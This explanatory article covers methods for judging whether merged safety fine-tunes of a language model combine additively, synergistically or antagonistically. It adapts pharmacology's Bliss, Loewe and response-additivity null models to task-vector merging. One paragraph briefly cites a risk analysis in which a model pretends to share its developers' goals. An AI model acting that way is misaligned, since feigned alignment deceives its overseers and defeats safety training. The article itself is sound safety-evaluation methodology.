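# Testing whether merged safety behaviors combine additively, synergistically or antagonistically

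## What does it mean to merge two safety behaviors, and what counts as an interaction?

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into a single network without further training. Language model developers merge models to reuse existing work. For example, one team might train a model to refuse dangerous requests while another trains a copy of the same model to answer honestly. Simple arithmetic on the two sets of weights then produces one model that should do both. The merged model may do both about as well as the separate results suggest, or better, or worse. Pharmacologists study the same question for pairs of drugs, and much of their method applies here.

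### Fine-tuning and task vectors

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The base model is the model that the separate fine-tunes start from, even if it has already had general training in following instructions.

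In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) proposed representing the effect of fine-tuning as a task vector, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. Adding the whole vector to the base model gives exactly the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives a model with weights halfway between the two. The vector can also be subtracted to reduce a behavior. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

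A full fine-tune can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model and trains only a small addition to some of its weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, P and Q, so there is far less to train and store. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The task vector for each adapted weight matrix is PQ times a fixed scaling constant.

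Merging two LoRA fine-tunes therefore requires adding the products, P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂. Adding the thin matrices before multiplying gives (P₁ + P₂)(Q₁ + Q₂), which also contains the cross terms P₁Q₂ and P₂Q₁. These terms were not part of either fine-tune, so an interaction in such a merge could come solely from how the matrices were combined.

### From two vectors to one model

Given two task vectors from the same base, the merge is

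merge = base + a·(vector A) + b·(vector B)

The merge coefficients a and b set how much of each fine-tune goes in, and they play the part of doses. Averaging two fine-tunes is the case a = b = 0.5, because

½(base + vector A) + ½(base + vector B) = base + 0.5·(vector A) + 0.5·(vector B)

An averaged model carries each fine-tune at half strength, which is easy to forget when comparing it with its full-strength parents. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, added task vectors at a coefficient of 1, while Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two safety fine-tunes at 0.5 each.

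Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared base model perhaps the most critical condition for a successful merge. Fine-tunes of one model usually stay close enough together that weights partway between theirs still make a working network. Networks trained from separate random starts arrange their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights typically destroys what both had learned.

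A merging operator is the rule that combines the vectors. Arcee's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit, includes the four that come up most often.

- Linear averaging takes the weighted mean of the models' weights. With a shared base this shrinks each task vector and adds the results, so changes that point in opposite directions partly cancel.
- SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which avoids the loss of length that a straight average causes. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, describe it as an extension of simple averaging. The difference can vanish in practice: the models of Choudhary and colleagues lay so close to their base in direction (cosine similarity above 0.99987 in every layer) that SLERP collapsed onto the linear average.
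- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, first sets the small entries of each task vector to zero, keeping the top 20% in the default recipe. For each weight it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the entries that have that sign. If A raises a weight by 0.5 and B lowers it by 0.2, and both entries survive the trimming, a plain average gives +0.15 and TIES gives +0.5.
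- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deletes a random share p of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected size of every entry the same. At p = 0.9, one entry in ten survives, at ten times its size. DARE only prepares the vectors, so another operator has to finish the job, as in the combination DARE-TIES.

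The formula with a and b describes addition and averaging exactly. It fits TIES only loosely, because which of A's entries TIES keeps depends partly on B's entries. A's contribution therefore depends on B before the network processes any prompt, so an interaction in a TIES merge may come from the merge operator and have little to do with refusal or honesty.

Even when a merge adds the weights exactly, the behaviors may not add, because a neural network is a nonlinear function of its weights. Song and Zheng warn that combined task vectors can produce behavior that simple linear models do not predict.

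### How safety behaviors get their scores

The basic measure is the failure rate, the share of test prompts on which the model fails to show the intended behavior. For refusal training, this is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. Published papers use several names for nearly the same quantity. *LSSF* (2026) reports refusal rates on three sets of harmful questions, where higher is better, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports an attack success rate, a refusal rate and a harm score.

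A model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero, so a refusal test also needs harmless prompts, on which a refusal counts as over-refusal. When Choudhary and colleagues trained a small model on WildJailbreak, a large collection of adversarial prompts, its failure rate on such prompts fell from 71.3% to 12.0%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 7.1% to 26.2%.

A broken model can also look safe. Ilharco and colleagues tested a comparison method that trained GPT-2 to get worse at predicting toxic text. It reduced toxic outputs to 0.0%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to above ten billion, so the model barely functioned as a language model.

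Honesty tests often use multiple-choice questions with a known right answer, so a short program can compute the accuracy. Hitit and colleagues' sixteen benchmarks include TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

Free-form answers need a judge, which is now usually another model. *LSSF* uses Llama-Guard3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to decide what counts as a refusal. Ilharco and colleagues scored a thousand outputs with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. Judges make mistakes, and where those mistakes occur matters when testing for interactions.

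### Four models and one subtraction

The smallest experiment that can detect an interaction compares four models: the base, the base with A alone, the base with B alone, and the base with both. The models with A or B alone are single-vector controls, and each uses its task vector at the same coefficient as in the merge. When a = b = 1, these controls are the two fine-tuned models.

Next comes a null model, a rule that says what the merge would score if the fine-tunes did not interact. The simplest is response additivity, which adds the two changes to the base score. Write base, A, B and AB for the four measured scores. A alone changes the score by A − base and B alone by B − base, so the predicted score is A + B − base. The interaction is the measured score minus that prediction:

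interaction = AB − A − B + base

Researchers outside model merging use the same subtraction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) subtracts the sum of the baseline and the separate effects from the actual result for a prompt with three demands. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, calculate their no-interaction prediction for merged models the same way, but use the scores a network gives to each possible next word instead of a pass rate.

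Regrouping the terms gives (AB − B) − (A − base), which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A on its own. Some published factorial analyses report half of this quantity. For example, in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of design choices in small language models, an interaction contrast of 0.012 means that switching one ingredient on changes the other's benefit by about 0.024.

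Judging errors bias the measured interaction only if they differ across the four failure rates. If a judge overstates every rate by five points, the errors cancel, because two of the rates are added and two are subtracted. But if it overstates only the merged model's rate by five points, perhaps because merged models produce odd half-refusals, the error adds five points to the measured interaction.

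In a constructed example, the base model fails on 40% of harmful prompts, fine-tune A alone on 20%, fine-tune B alone on 10%, and the merge on 7%. A lowers the failure rate by 20 points and B by 30, so response additivity predicts 40 − 20 − 30 = −10% for the merge. The interaction is 7 − (−10) = +17 points. For failure rates, a positive interaction means the merge is less safe than predicted, which is antagonism under response additivity, and a negative one means synergy. The signs swap for refusal rates or accuracy.

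A model can't fail on −10% of prompts, so the 17-point difference, though calculated correctly, is measured from an impossible prediction. Other null models never predict a negative rate, and they lead to a different conclusion from the same four numbers.

### Good, better than its parents, or as predicted?

Three questions about a merge are easy to confuse: whether it meets some standard or at least improves on the base, whether it is worse than its parents, and whether it differs from the prediction based on its parents. Only the third is about interaction, and almost any combination of answers is possible. The constructed failure rates below show three cases, all judged by response additivity.

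| Case | Base | A alone | B alone | Predicted | Merge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive and bad | 40% | 35% | 45% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Antagonistic and acceptable | 40% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| Synergistic and worse than A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

In the top row, B might be an honesty fine-tune that makes the model slightly more willing to answer any prompt. The merge is no safer than the base model, but the damage comes from B rather than from merging, and a test of B alone would have found it. In the middle row, the merge fails on 8% of prompts, which is better than both parents but worse than predicted. Most developers would still take it. In the bottom row, the merge does better than predicted, but a developer who cared only about refusals should still ship A on its own.

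The answers to these questions can differ widely in real data. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) combined aids for a language-model agent rather than merging weights, but the interaction is calculated the same way. On a reading-comprehension test, the plain model scored 10.7. Adding an 18-word instruction raised the score to 76.9, adding a richer software harness instead raised it to 78.6, and using both raised it to 80.8. The combination scored highest of the four, yet the interaction is −64 points. Both aids mostly repaired the same fault, answers in the wrong format, so adding the second left little more to repair. Two safety fine-tunes that teach a model to refuse the same prompts would presumably show the same pattern.

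The merging literature uses "interference" in senses that do not establish whether a merge is additive, synergistic or antagonistic. Hitit and colleagues look for "constructive interference", meaning a merge that outperforms the base and every model that went into it. The antagonistic merge in the table would meet this definition. Yadav and colleagues use "interference" for clashes between parameter values, such as opposite signs, which may or may not cause an interaction in behavior.

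### Why it matters for testing

If safety behaviors combine additively, a developer can test them one at a time. With twelve fine-tunes of one base model, thirteen evaluations (the base and each fine-tune alone) would predict the scores of all 4,096 possible combinations at the tested coefficients. If the behaviors interact, those thirteen evaluations are not enough, and there are 66 pairs to check, plus larger combinations. Ilharco and colleagues built all 256 subsets of eight image-classification tasks. Hitit and colleagues had twelve fine-tunes for each of four base models, too many to merge in every combination, so they sampled fifteen subsets at each merge size.

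The same applies when a team replaces its honesty fine-tune with a newer version. If the effects are additive, the team can score the new version alone and keep its existing refusal results. If the two behaviors interact, those results apply only to the old merge, and the team has to rerun the harmful prompts on the new one.

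## What should a merge score if the two fine-tunes act independently?

In the constructed example, with failure rates of 40% for the base model, 20% for fine-tune A, 10% for fine-tune B and 7% for the merge, response additivity predicted an impossible failure rate of −10% for the merge. This problem is well known in drug research. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* (Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif, 2017) gives the example of two drugs that each kill 60% of cells, for which adding the effects predicts that 120% of cells die.

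Two other null models from pharmacology also need only the scores of the base and the single fine-tunes. Bliss independence multiplies the fractions of failures that each fine-tune leaves, and highest single agent predicts that the merge will match the better fine-tune. Both predict possible scores for the example, but the merge is antagonistic under Bliss independence and synergistic under highest single agent. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about how many of the same failures A and B repair. Model developers can measure that overlap by running both fine-tunes on the same prompts, whereas doctors can't observe it in patients.

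### Response additivity

predicted failure = fail(A) + fail(B) − fail(base)

Pharmacologists also call this null model the linear interaction effect, and they usually test it with the interaction term of a factorial analysis of variance. The model assumes that each drug's effect rises linearly with dose, starting from zero (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015, *Analysis of drug combinations*), but most real dose–effect curves are nonlinear.

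Suppose a pass-or-fail test has 1,000 harmful prompts. The base model fails on 400, A on 200 and B on 100. If neither fine-tune fails on a prompt that the base model passed, A repairs 200 of the base model's failures and B repairs 300. Under response additivity, the merge should repair 500. This assumes that A and B never repair the same prompt, but the base model has only 400 failures, so A and B must both repair at least 100 of the same prompts.

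The assumption is more reasonable when the effects are small. If A repaired 40 of the 400 failures and B repaired 60, the two sets of repaired prompts could easily be separate, and even if they overlapped at random, they would share only about 6.

### Bliss independence

Chester Bliss published his model in 1939, in a paper on poisons applied jointly. He reasoned that if two poisons act independently, the fraction surviving both is the product of the fractions surviving each (recounted in Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024, *The many dimensions of combination therapy*). If one poison leaves half the cells alive and another leaves a quarter, the two together will leave an eighth.

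This version assumes that everything survives when there is no poison. The matching assumption for a merge would be a base model that fails on every prompt, and the base model here fails on only 40%. The fix is to apply the multiplication to the base model's failures alone. A leaves 20/40, or half, of them, and B leaves 10/40, or a quarter. Together they should leave an eighth of 40%, which is 5%. In general:

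predicted failure = fail(A) × fail(B) / fail(base)

Leaving out the division gives 20% × 10% = 2%, which is too low because it counts the base model's existing refusals twice, once for each fine-tune. The correct prediction under Bliss independence is 5%, so the merge's 7% is antagonistic by 2 percentage points.

The gap between the Bliss and response-additivity predictions is the base failure rate times the share of failures that A repairs times the share that B repairs, here 40 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 15 points. These are the failures that both A and B would repair by chance, which response additivity counts twice. If each fine-tune repaired only a tenth of the failures, the gap would be 0.4 points and the choice between Bliss and response additivity would hardly matter.

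The formula can give a badly wrong prediction for a rate that the fine-tunes raise. Suppose the base model refuses 2% of harmless prompts, A refuses 10% and B refuses 12%. The formula predicts that the merge will refuse 60%, because A multiplied the rate by five and B by six. Bliss's argument is about what remains after each agent has acted, so here it applies to the harmless prompts that the model still answers. That gives 90% × 88% / 98% = 80.8% answered, or an over-refusal rate of 19.2%. When one fine-tune lowers a rate and the other raises it, neither version has a clear interpretation as a probability.

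### Highest single agent

predicted failure = the lower of fail(A) and fail(B)

This null model goes back to a 1940 classification by the pharmacologist John Gaddum. As Palmer and Sorger (2017) summarize it in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, a combination is synergistic if it is stronger than its strongest drug, antagonistic if it is weaker, and independent if it is equal. In the example, the prediction is 10%, and the merge beats it by 3 points.

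The assumption is that the weaker fine-tune adds nothing, as if all 200 of A's repairs were among B's 300. That makes the prediction easy to exceed. If A repaired mostly role-play prompts and B mostly prompts in other languages, a merge that kept a good part of both sets of repairs would exceed it without any interaction. Foucquier and Guedj accept the model as a test of whether a combination improves on its parts, but regard a positive result as very limited evidence of synergy unless one of the drugs does nothing on its own. Hitit and colleagues use almost the same criterion for "constructive interference" in merges.

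| Null model | Prediction | Merge minus prediction | Verdict on the 7% merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response additivity | −10% | +17 points | Antagonism |
| Bliss independence | 5% | +2 points | Antagonism |
| Highest single agent | 10% | −3 points | Synergy |

The three predictions always fall in this order when both fine-tunes reduce failures, so the same merge can be antagonistic under response additivity and synergistic under Bliss independence. For example, the acceptable merge in the earlier table has an 8% failure rate, which is 3 points above the response-additivity prediction but below the Bliss prediction of 25% × 20% / 40% = 12.5%.

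### Counting failures on the same prompts

Bliss independence assumes that neither agent changes how the other works. It also assumes statistical independence, meaning that B is equally likely to repair a failure whether or not A also repairs it. The first assumption can hold without the second, and then the Bliss prediction is wrong even though the agents don't interact.

*Study Designs for Evaluation of Combination Treatment* calculates the expected share of responders to a combination by adding the shares who respond to drug A and to drug B, then subtracting the share who respond to both. Clinical researchers can't check this directly because the group that responds to both is hypothetical, and no trial measures it. With language models, a developer can run both fine-tuned models on the same prompts and count the prompts on which both fail. The share of prompts on which both fail is the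 failure rate of the union, which treats a prompt as safe if at least one model handles it.

In the example, the two fine-tunes could both fail on anywhere from 0 to 100 of the 1,000 prompts:

| Overlap in failures | Both fail on | Union fails on | Merge (7%) minus union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the failures are complementary | 0 prompts | 0% | +7 points |
| What chance predicts | 50 prompts | 5% | +2 points |
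| More than chance predicts | 80 prompts | 8% | −1 point |
| Every failure of B is also a failure of A | 100 prompts | 10% | −3 points |

The Bliss figure equals the union at one particular amount of overlap, and the highest-single-agent figure equals it at the largest possible overlap. If the two fine-tunes shared 80 failures, the merge would do slightly better than the union but still fall short of the Bliss prediction.

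Bliss allowed for correlated susceptibility from the start. *Drug Combinations* (Vakil and Trappe, 2019) gives his full formula, which includes a correlation r between susceptibility to the first agent and susceptibility to the second. Setting r = 0 gives the usual Bliss rule, and r = 1 gives the effect of the stronger agent alone. In the example, the predicted failure rate is (5 + 5r)%, so r = 0.4 would account for the whole 7%. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* (Arun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to negative correlations, where one drug tends to work on the cells that the other spares. At r = −1, the predicted failure rate in the example falls to zero.

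The correlation between A's and B's failures should include only the prompts on which the base model fails. Suppose the base model fails 400 of 1,000 prompts, and A and B share exactly 50 of those failures, as chance predicts. Across all 1,000 prompts, their failures still have a correlation of 0.25, because both models pass the 600 prompts that the base model already handled. A researcher who used the full test set would therefore see dependence even though Bliss independence holds exactly.

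Even then, differences in prompt difficulty can make failures overlap. Suppose half of the 400 base failures are easy to repair and half are hard. A still fails on 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, while B still fails on 5% and 45%. Their totals are still 200 and 100 failures. If A and B are independent within each group, they share 2 easy failures and 72 hard ones, so the union fails on 7.4% of all prompts. The merge's 7% is slightly better than that, so its apparent 2 points of Bliss antagonism came from pooling easy and hard prompts.

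A developer can reduce this problem by applying the Bliss formula separately to each type of attack and adding up the predicted failures, or avoid it by counting the union. A model that samples its answers may fail a prompt on one attempt and pass it on the next, so the count should use several answers per prompt or a setting with no randomness.

### How much overlap to expect

Palmer and Sorger studied how far this kind of overlap explains the success of cancer drug combinations. They applied the highest-single-agent rule to each patient instead of to the average, so that each patient benefits only from the better of the two drugs, which they call independent drug action. In a melanoma trial, 24% of patients responded to ipilimumab and 54% to nivolumab. The median time before the disease progressed was 3 months with ipilimumab, 7 months with nivolumab, and more than 12 months with both.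 To test whether this needed synergy, they simulated patients by drawing a response to each drug at random from the trial data and keeping the better one. The simulation predicted 14 months, and adding a weak correlation of about 0.25 between the two responses brought the prediction closer to the trial result. The combination could therefore look far better than either drug without any patient gaining from having both.

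They measured overlap more directly in xenografts, which are pieces of a patient's tumor growing in mice. Several mice can carry the same tumor and get different drugs, much as several models can answer the same prompt. Of 41 stomach tumors, 27% went at least three months without progressing on the drug alpelisib, 17% did so on another drug, LLM871, and 41% did so on at least one of the two. Adding the two rates gives 44%, Bliss's multiplication gives 39%, and the better drug alone gives 27%, so Bliss came close to the actual 41% for this pair.

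Responses to most pairs of drugs were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.37, rising to 0.51 for drugs with related targets. If safety fine-tunes follow the same pattern, two versions of refusal training should share more failures than refusal training and debiasing do.

Arun and colleagues found much less correlation in cell cultures. They fitted their model to 26 combination experiments on one line of breast cancer cells and got an average correlation of 0.03, ranging from −0.14 to 0.21. The two sets of figures come from different methods, but the contrast fits the argument about difficulty, because cells from one line are nearly identical and tumors from different patients vary a great deal. A set of harmful prompts probably varies more like the tumors, and if so, the plain Bliss formula will tend to predict too few failures for a merge.

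*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three techniques that rely on the standard training pipeline were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with feedback from an AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Representation engineering, which works on a model's internal activations, was vulnerable to only two of the seven.

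Dung and Mai also show how much the overlap can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Their comparison of techniques is theoretical, with no models run, and the conditions they considered concern catastrophic risks more than individual harmful prompts. It is a reason to expect overlap between fine-tunes that use similar methods, but it doesn't provide a value of r for any particular pair.

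Synergy is seldom needed to explain the benefit of drug combinations in patients. About a third of the combinations that Palmer and Sorger examined in human trials did better than independent action predicted. *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer* (2023) used a null model that is harder to beat, because it also counts some benefit from each patient's weaker drug. It found that 95% of the combinations approved in the United States between 1995 and 2020 were additive or less than additive. Vis, Jaaks and colleagues tested 51 combinations on 757 cell lines in *A pan-cancer screen identifies drug combination benefit in cancer cell lines* (2024) and also found synergy to be rare, at 11%. These results don't show how often merged models are synergistic, but they are a reason not to call a merge synergistic just because it beats both of its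 parents.

### The union is a benchmark for the merge

A system could achieve the union's score on harmful prompts by running A and B side by side and refusing whenever either one refuses. It would need the computing power of two models, and it would also refuse every harmless prompt that either model refuses. With over-refusal rates of 10% and 12%, the system would refuse between 12% and 22% of harmless prompts.

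A merge is a single network that answers each prompt once, and adding weights includes no step that compares A's answer with B's and keeps the safer one. The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because two drugs in the same patient are still separate molecules, whereas two task vectors may change the same weights, and the merged network has only their sum. The union is useful because it gives the score a merge would get if it kept every success of both parents and added none of its own.

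A merge can get close to the union's score without behaving like the union. Suppose A and B share 50 failures and the merge fails on 70 prompts. The merge may fail on all 50 shared failures and on 20 prompts that at least one parent handled. Or it may fail on only 10 of the shared failures and on 60 other prompts, so it would handle 40 prompts that both parents failed. The score is 2 points worse than the union either way, but the second merge has changed far more. Comparing results prompt by prompt distinguishes the two cases.

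The union should be calculated from the single-vector controls. For an averaged merge, the union of the full-strength fine-tunes would instead show what a developer lost by merging.

### Bliss, Loewe and the Saariselkä agreement

Nyhoegen and colleagues trace pharmacology's argument about null models to before Bliss's paper, when Wilhelm Frei asked in 1913 what to expect if a small dose of one drug is added to a larger dose of another. The doses add if the second drug acts like a little more of the first, but if each drug has its own separate effect, then the effects add. From 1926 onward, Siegfried Walter Loewe developed the first idea into Loewe additivity, which treats two agents as interchangeable doses of one agent. Bliss's multiplication is closer to the second idea, and rival schools later formed around the two models.

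Supporters of Loewe additivity often point to the sham combination, in which a researcher unknowingly mixes a drug with itself. A drug can't interact with itself, so a good null model should show no interaction. In Foucquier and Guedj's example, a dose of 4 units has a 25% effect. For two such doses, response additivity predicts a 50% effect and Bliss independence predicts about 44%. But the drug's dose-response curve is steep, and 8 units have a 91% effect, so under both models the drug would appear strongly synergistic with itself.

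Nyhoegen and colleagues answer that the test is unfair to Bliss, who meant his model for drugs with different targets. He had a separate category for drugs with the same target, which works much like Loewe's model. On this view the two models complement each other, and the choice between them depends on how the drugs work. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), however, argue in *What is synergy?* that little evidence supports matching models to mechanisms, and that researchers should use both models to find combinations worth investigating.

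For merges, following Tang and colleagues' caution seems safer. Two refusal fine-tunes trained on similar data are nearly a sham combination, while a refusal fine-tune and a debiasing one may be closer to Bliss's case. But a developer usually doesn't know which parts of the network each fine-tune changed or whether both affect the same mechanism, and so has little basis for picking a single null model.

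In 1992, researchers meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed that no null model was best for every purpose and asked authors to name the one they used, by writing "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" instead of "synergy" alone. Tang and colleagues think researchers still choose by habit or preference, and tend to favor whichever model predicts a smaller combined effect, because that makes synergy easier to find. *A foundation for reference models for drug combinations* (De Mulder and Kuiper, 2020) still describes the meaning of "no interaction" as debated. To avoid picking a null model for the result it gives, a team testing a merge can choose its main model before scoring the merge, and publish all four failure rates so that others can calculate the scores under other models.

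Tang and colleagues propose a five-step scale that uses several null models at once. A combination worse than both of its drugs shows strong antagonism, and one that falls between them shows weak antagonism. They call a combination non-interacting if it beats both drugs but neither the Bliss nor the Loewe prediction. Beating one of the two predictions is weak synergy, and beating both is strong synergy. The example merge beats both of its parents but falls short of the Bliss prediction, so it is either non-interacting or weakly synergistic. Deciding between them requires a Loewe prediction, which has to be computed from scores for each fine-tune at several merge coefficients.

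## How does the strength of each fine-tune enter the comparison?

Loewe additivity is based on how much of A alone, or of B alone, would have the same effect as the merge. The amount of each is its merge coefficient. To measure how the score depends on that coefficient, a developer adds one task vector to the base model at several coefficients and scores each resulting model. This requires no further training, so each extra point needs only one more evaluation.

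### Coefficient curves

Pharmacologists call the result a dose-response curve, and they usually fit it with the Hill equation. For failure rates it reads:

failure at coefficient d = floor + (base − floor) / (1 + (d/C)^h)

The floor is the lowest failure rate the fine-tune can reach at any strength. C is the coefficient that gives half of the drop from the base failure rate to the floor, so a smaller C means a more potent fine-tune. The Hill slope h sets how steeply the failure rate falls around C. With a base rate of 40%, a floor of 10% and C = 0.5, the failure rate at a coefficient of 0.5 is 25% for any slope. At 0.25, it is 30% if h = 1 and 38% if h = 4. At 1.0, it is 20% if h = 1 and 12% if h = 4.

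Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured curves like these for the whole of a model's instruction tuning by merging pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions in steps of 0.1. They wanted to recover calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which instruction tuning had badly damaged. Intermediate merges recovered much of it. For Gemma-3-12B, the curves for three benchmarks were very different. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and ToxiGen tests for toxic text, with higher scores being safer.

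| Coefficient | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 19.4% | 42.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 34.8% | 44.1% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 44.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 55.5% | 43.2% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 75.1% | 41.4% | 58.2 |
| 1.0 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1% | 39.8% | 86.4 |

Instruction-following improves fairly steadily, while knowledge rises slightly and then falls. The toxicity score hardly changes over the first half of the range, then gains 28 points in the last tenth. Qwen2.5-7B has a similar jump, from 58.1 at 0.9 to 82.8 at 1.0. The jump may not come entirely from the weights, since instruction-following had almost reached its final level by 0.9. A difference in how the evaluation ran the merged and official models could also produce it. Scoring a model at 0.95, or rebuilding the 1.0 model with the merging software, would help settle this.

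### Loewe additivity and the combination index

Suppose a developer wants a certain refusal rate on harmful prompts. A alone reaches it at a coefficient of 1.0 and B alone at 0.8, while the merge reaches it with 0.3 of each. The combination index adds up the fractions:

index = 0.3/1.0 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675

The merge contains 30% of the A and 37.5% of the B that would each be enough alone to reach the target. If A and B were interchangeable doses of one agent, the merge would have only 67.5% of what it needs, which is an index of 0.675. The merge still reaches the target, so the combination shows Loewe synergy. An index of 1 means Loewe additivity, and an index above 1 means Loewe antagonism. Without an interaction, the merge would have needed about 0.44 of each.

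On a graph with A's coefficient on one axis and B's on the other, the mixtures that give the same score form a line called an isobole. Loewe additivity predicts a straight isobole from 1.0 on A's axis to 0.8 on B's, passing through mixtures such as 0.5 of A with 0.4 of B. The measured merge, at 0.3 of each, lies between this line and the origin. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2019), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, point out that an isobole describes only one level of effect. Testing one target isn't enough, because a merge could be synergistic at a 90% refusal rate and antagonistic at 98%.

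The index measures an interaction in coefficients. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) instead measures it in percentage points, by subtracting the effect that Loewe additivity predicts from the observed effect. To calculate that prediction for the constructed example, where the merge has a 7% failure rate, suppose that both vectors have a coefficient of 1.0 and that either fine-tune could remove every failure if it were strong enough. Loewe additivity then predicts a failure rate of 8% for the merge if both curves have a Hill slope of 1, and 4.7% if both have a slope of 2.

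Bliss independence predicts 5% whether the slopes are 1 or 2. If the slopes are 1, the merge beats the Loewe prediction but not the Bliss one, which makes it weakly synergistic on the five-step scale of Tang and colleagues. If the slopes are 2, it beats neither prediction and counts as non-interacting. The four scores are the same in both cases, so only tests at other coefficients could show which case holds.

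When the two curves have different shapes, the result expected without interaction also depends on which fine-tune is converted into the other. Suppose A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of 2. B at 1.0 has the same effect as A at 3.0, so the merge is equivalent to 4.0 of A, and A's curve gives 8%. In the other direction, A at 1.0 has the same effect as B at 0.58, so the merge is equivalent to 1.58 of B, and B's curve gives 4.7%. The isobole equation gives 6.9%, which lies between them. Lederer and colleagues describe a cautious rule that treats any result between the two conversions as non-interactive, which would include the 7% merge. They prefer to average the two results, which gives 6.4%. On two labeled sets of drug combinations, scores based on this average matched the labels better than scores based on the isobole equation or Bliss independence.

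Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, favor the Hand model, which applies dose equivalence in many tiny steps instead of to the whole dose at once. It predicts 6.0% here. The merge is slightly antagonistic relative to that prediction, but the dose-based predictions differ from each other by more than the merge differs from 6.0%.

Averaged merges are easier to judge because, with 0.5 of each fine-tune, the Loewe prediction always falls between the scores of the two full-strength parents, provided that both curves are monotonic. If the parents fail on 20% and 10% of prompts, an averaged merge that fails on 25% is antagonistic under Loewe additivity, and one that fails on 8% is synergistic. Only a result between 10% and 20% requires the full curves.

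### Merging a task vector with itself

The sham combination of a drug with itself is mostly a thought experiment, but with task vectors it is simple arithmetic:

base + 0.5·(vector A) + 0.5·(vector A) = base + 1.0·(vector A)

Merging a fine-tune with itself, using a coefficient of 0.5 for each copy, gives the ordinary fine-tune, so a null model should show no interaction. Loewe additivity always meets this requirement, since 0.5/1.0 + 0.5/1.0 = 1. Bliss independence doesn't when the effect rises steeply with the coefficient. Suppose that 90% of the base model's failures remain at a coefficient of 0.5 and 30% remain at 1.0. The Bliss prediction for the merge is that 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, will remain. If the base failure rate is 40%, the predicted rate is 32.4% but the measured rate is 12%, so the fine-tune appears to have about 20 points of synergy with itself.

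A curve that flattens early produces the opposite error. If 40% of failures remain at a coefficient of 0.5 and 30% at 1.0, Bliss predicts 16% at 1.0, so the fine-tune appears antagonistic with itself. Bliss avoids both errors only if each equal step in the coefficient removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, as when 55% remain at 0.5 and 30% at 1.0. Response additivity avoids them only if the curve is a straight line. Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays*, raise the same objection to the interaction terms that statisticians routinely add to regression models. Such a term falsely indicates an interaction between two identical chemicals whenever their dose-response curve is nonlinear.

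The Gemma-3-12B scores show how large the error can be. Applying half of the instruction-tuning vector raised IFEval from 19.4% to 46.4%. For two halves, response additivity predicts 73.4% and Bliss independence predicts about 64%, while the full vector scored 77.1%. On ToxiGen, half of the vector gained only 0.1 points, so both null models predict about 43.4 for the full vector. It scored 86.4, which would appear as 43 points of synergy even though the two halves are the same vector.

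Two refusal fine-tunes trained on similar data could give a similar false result if a developer averaged them and compared the merge with half-strength controls. They would be an imperfect sham combination, because separate training runs produce different vectors even for the same task, which researchers have also measured in language models. The merging operator also matters. TIES averages the entries that agree in sign, so merging a vector with itself at a coefficient of 1.0 returns one trimmed copy instead of a doubled vector. A developer who counted that as a dose of 2.0 would mistake the operator's rescaling for an interaction.

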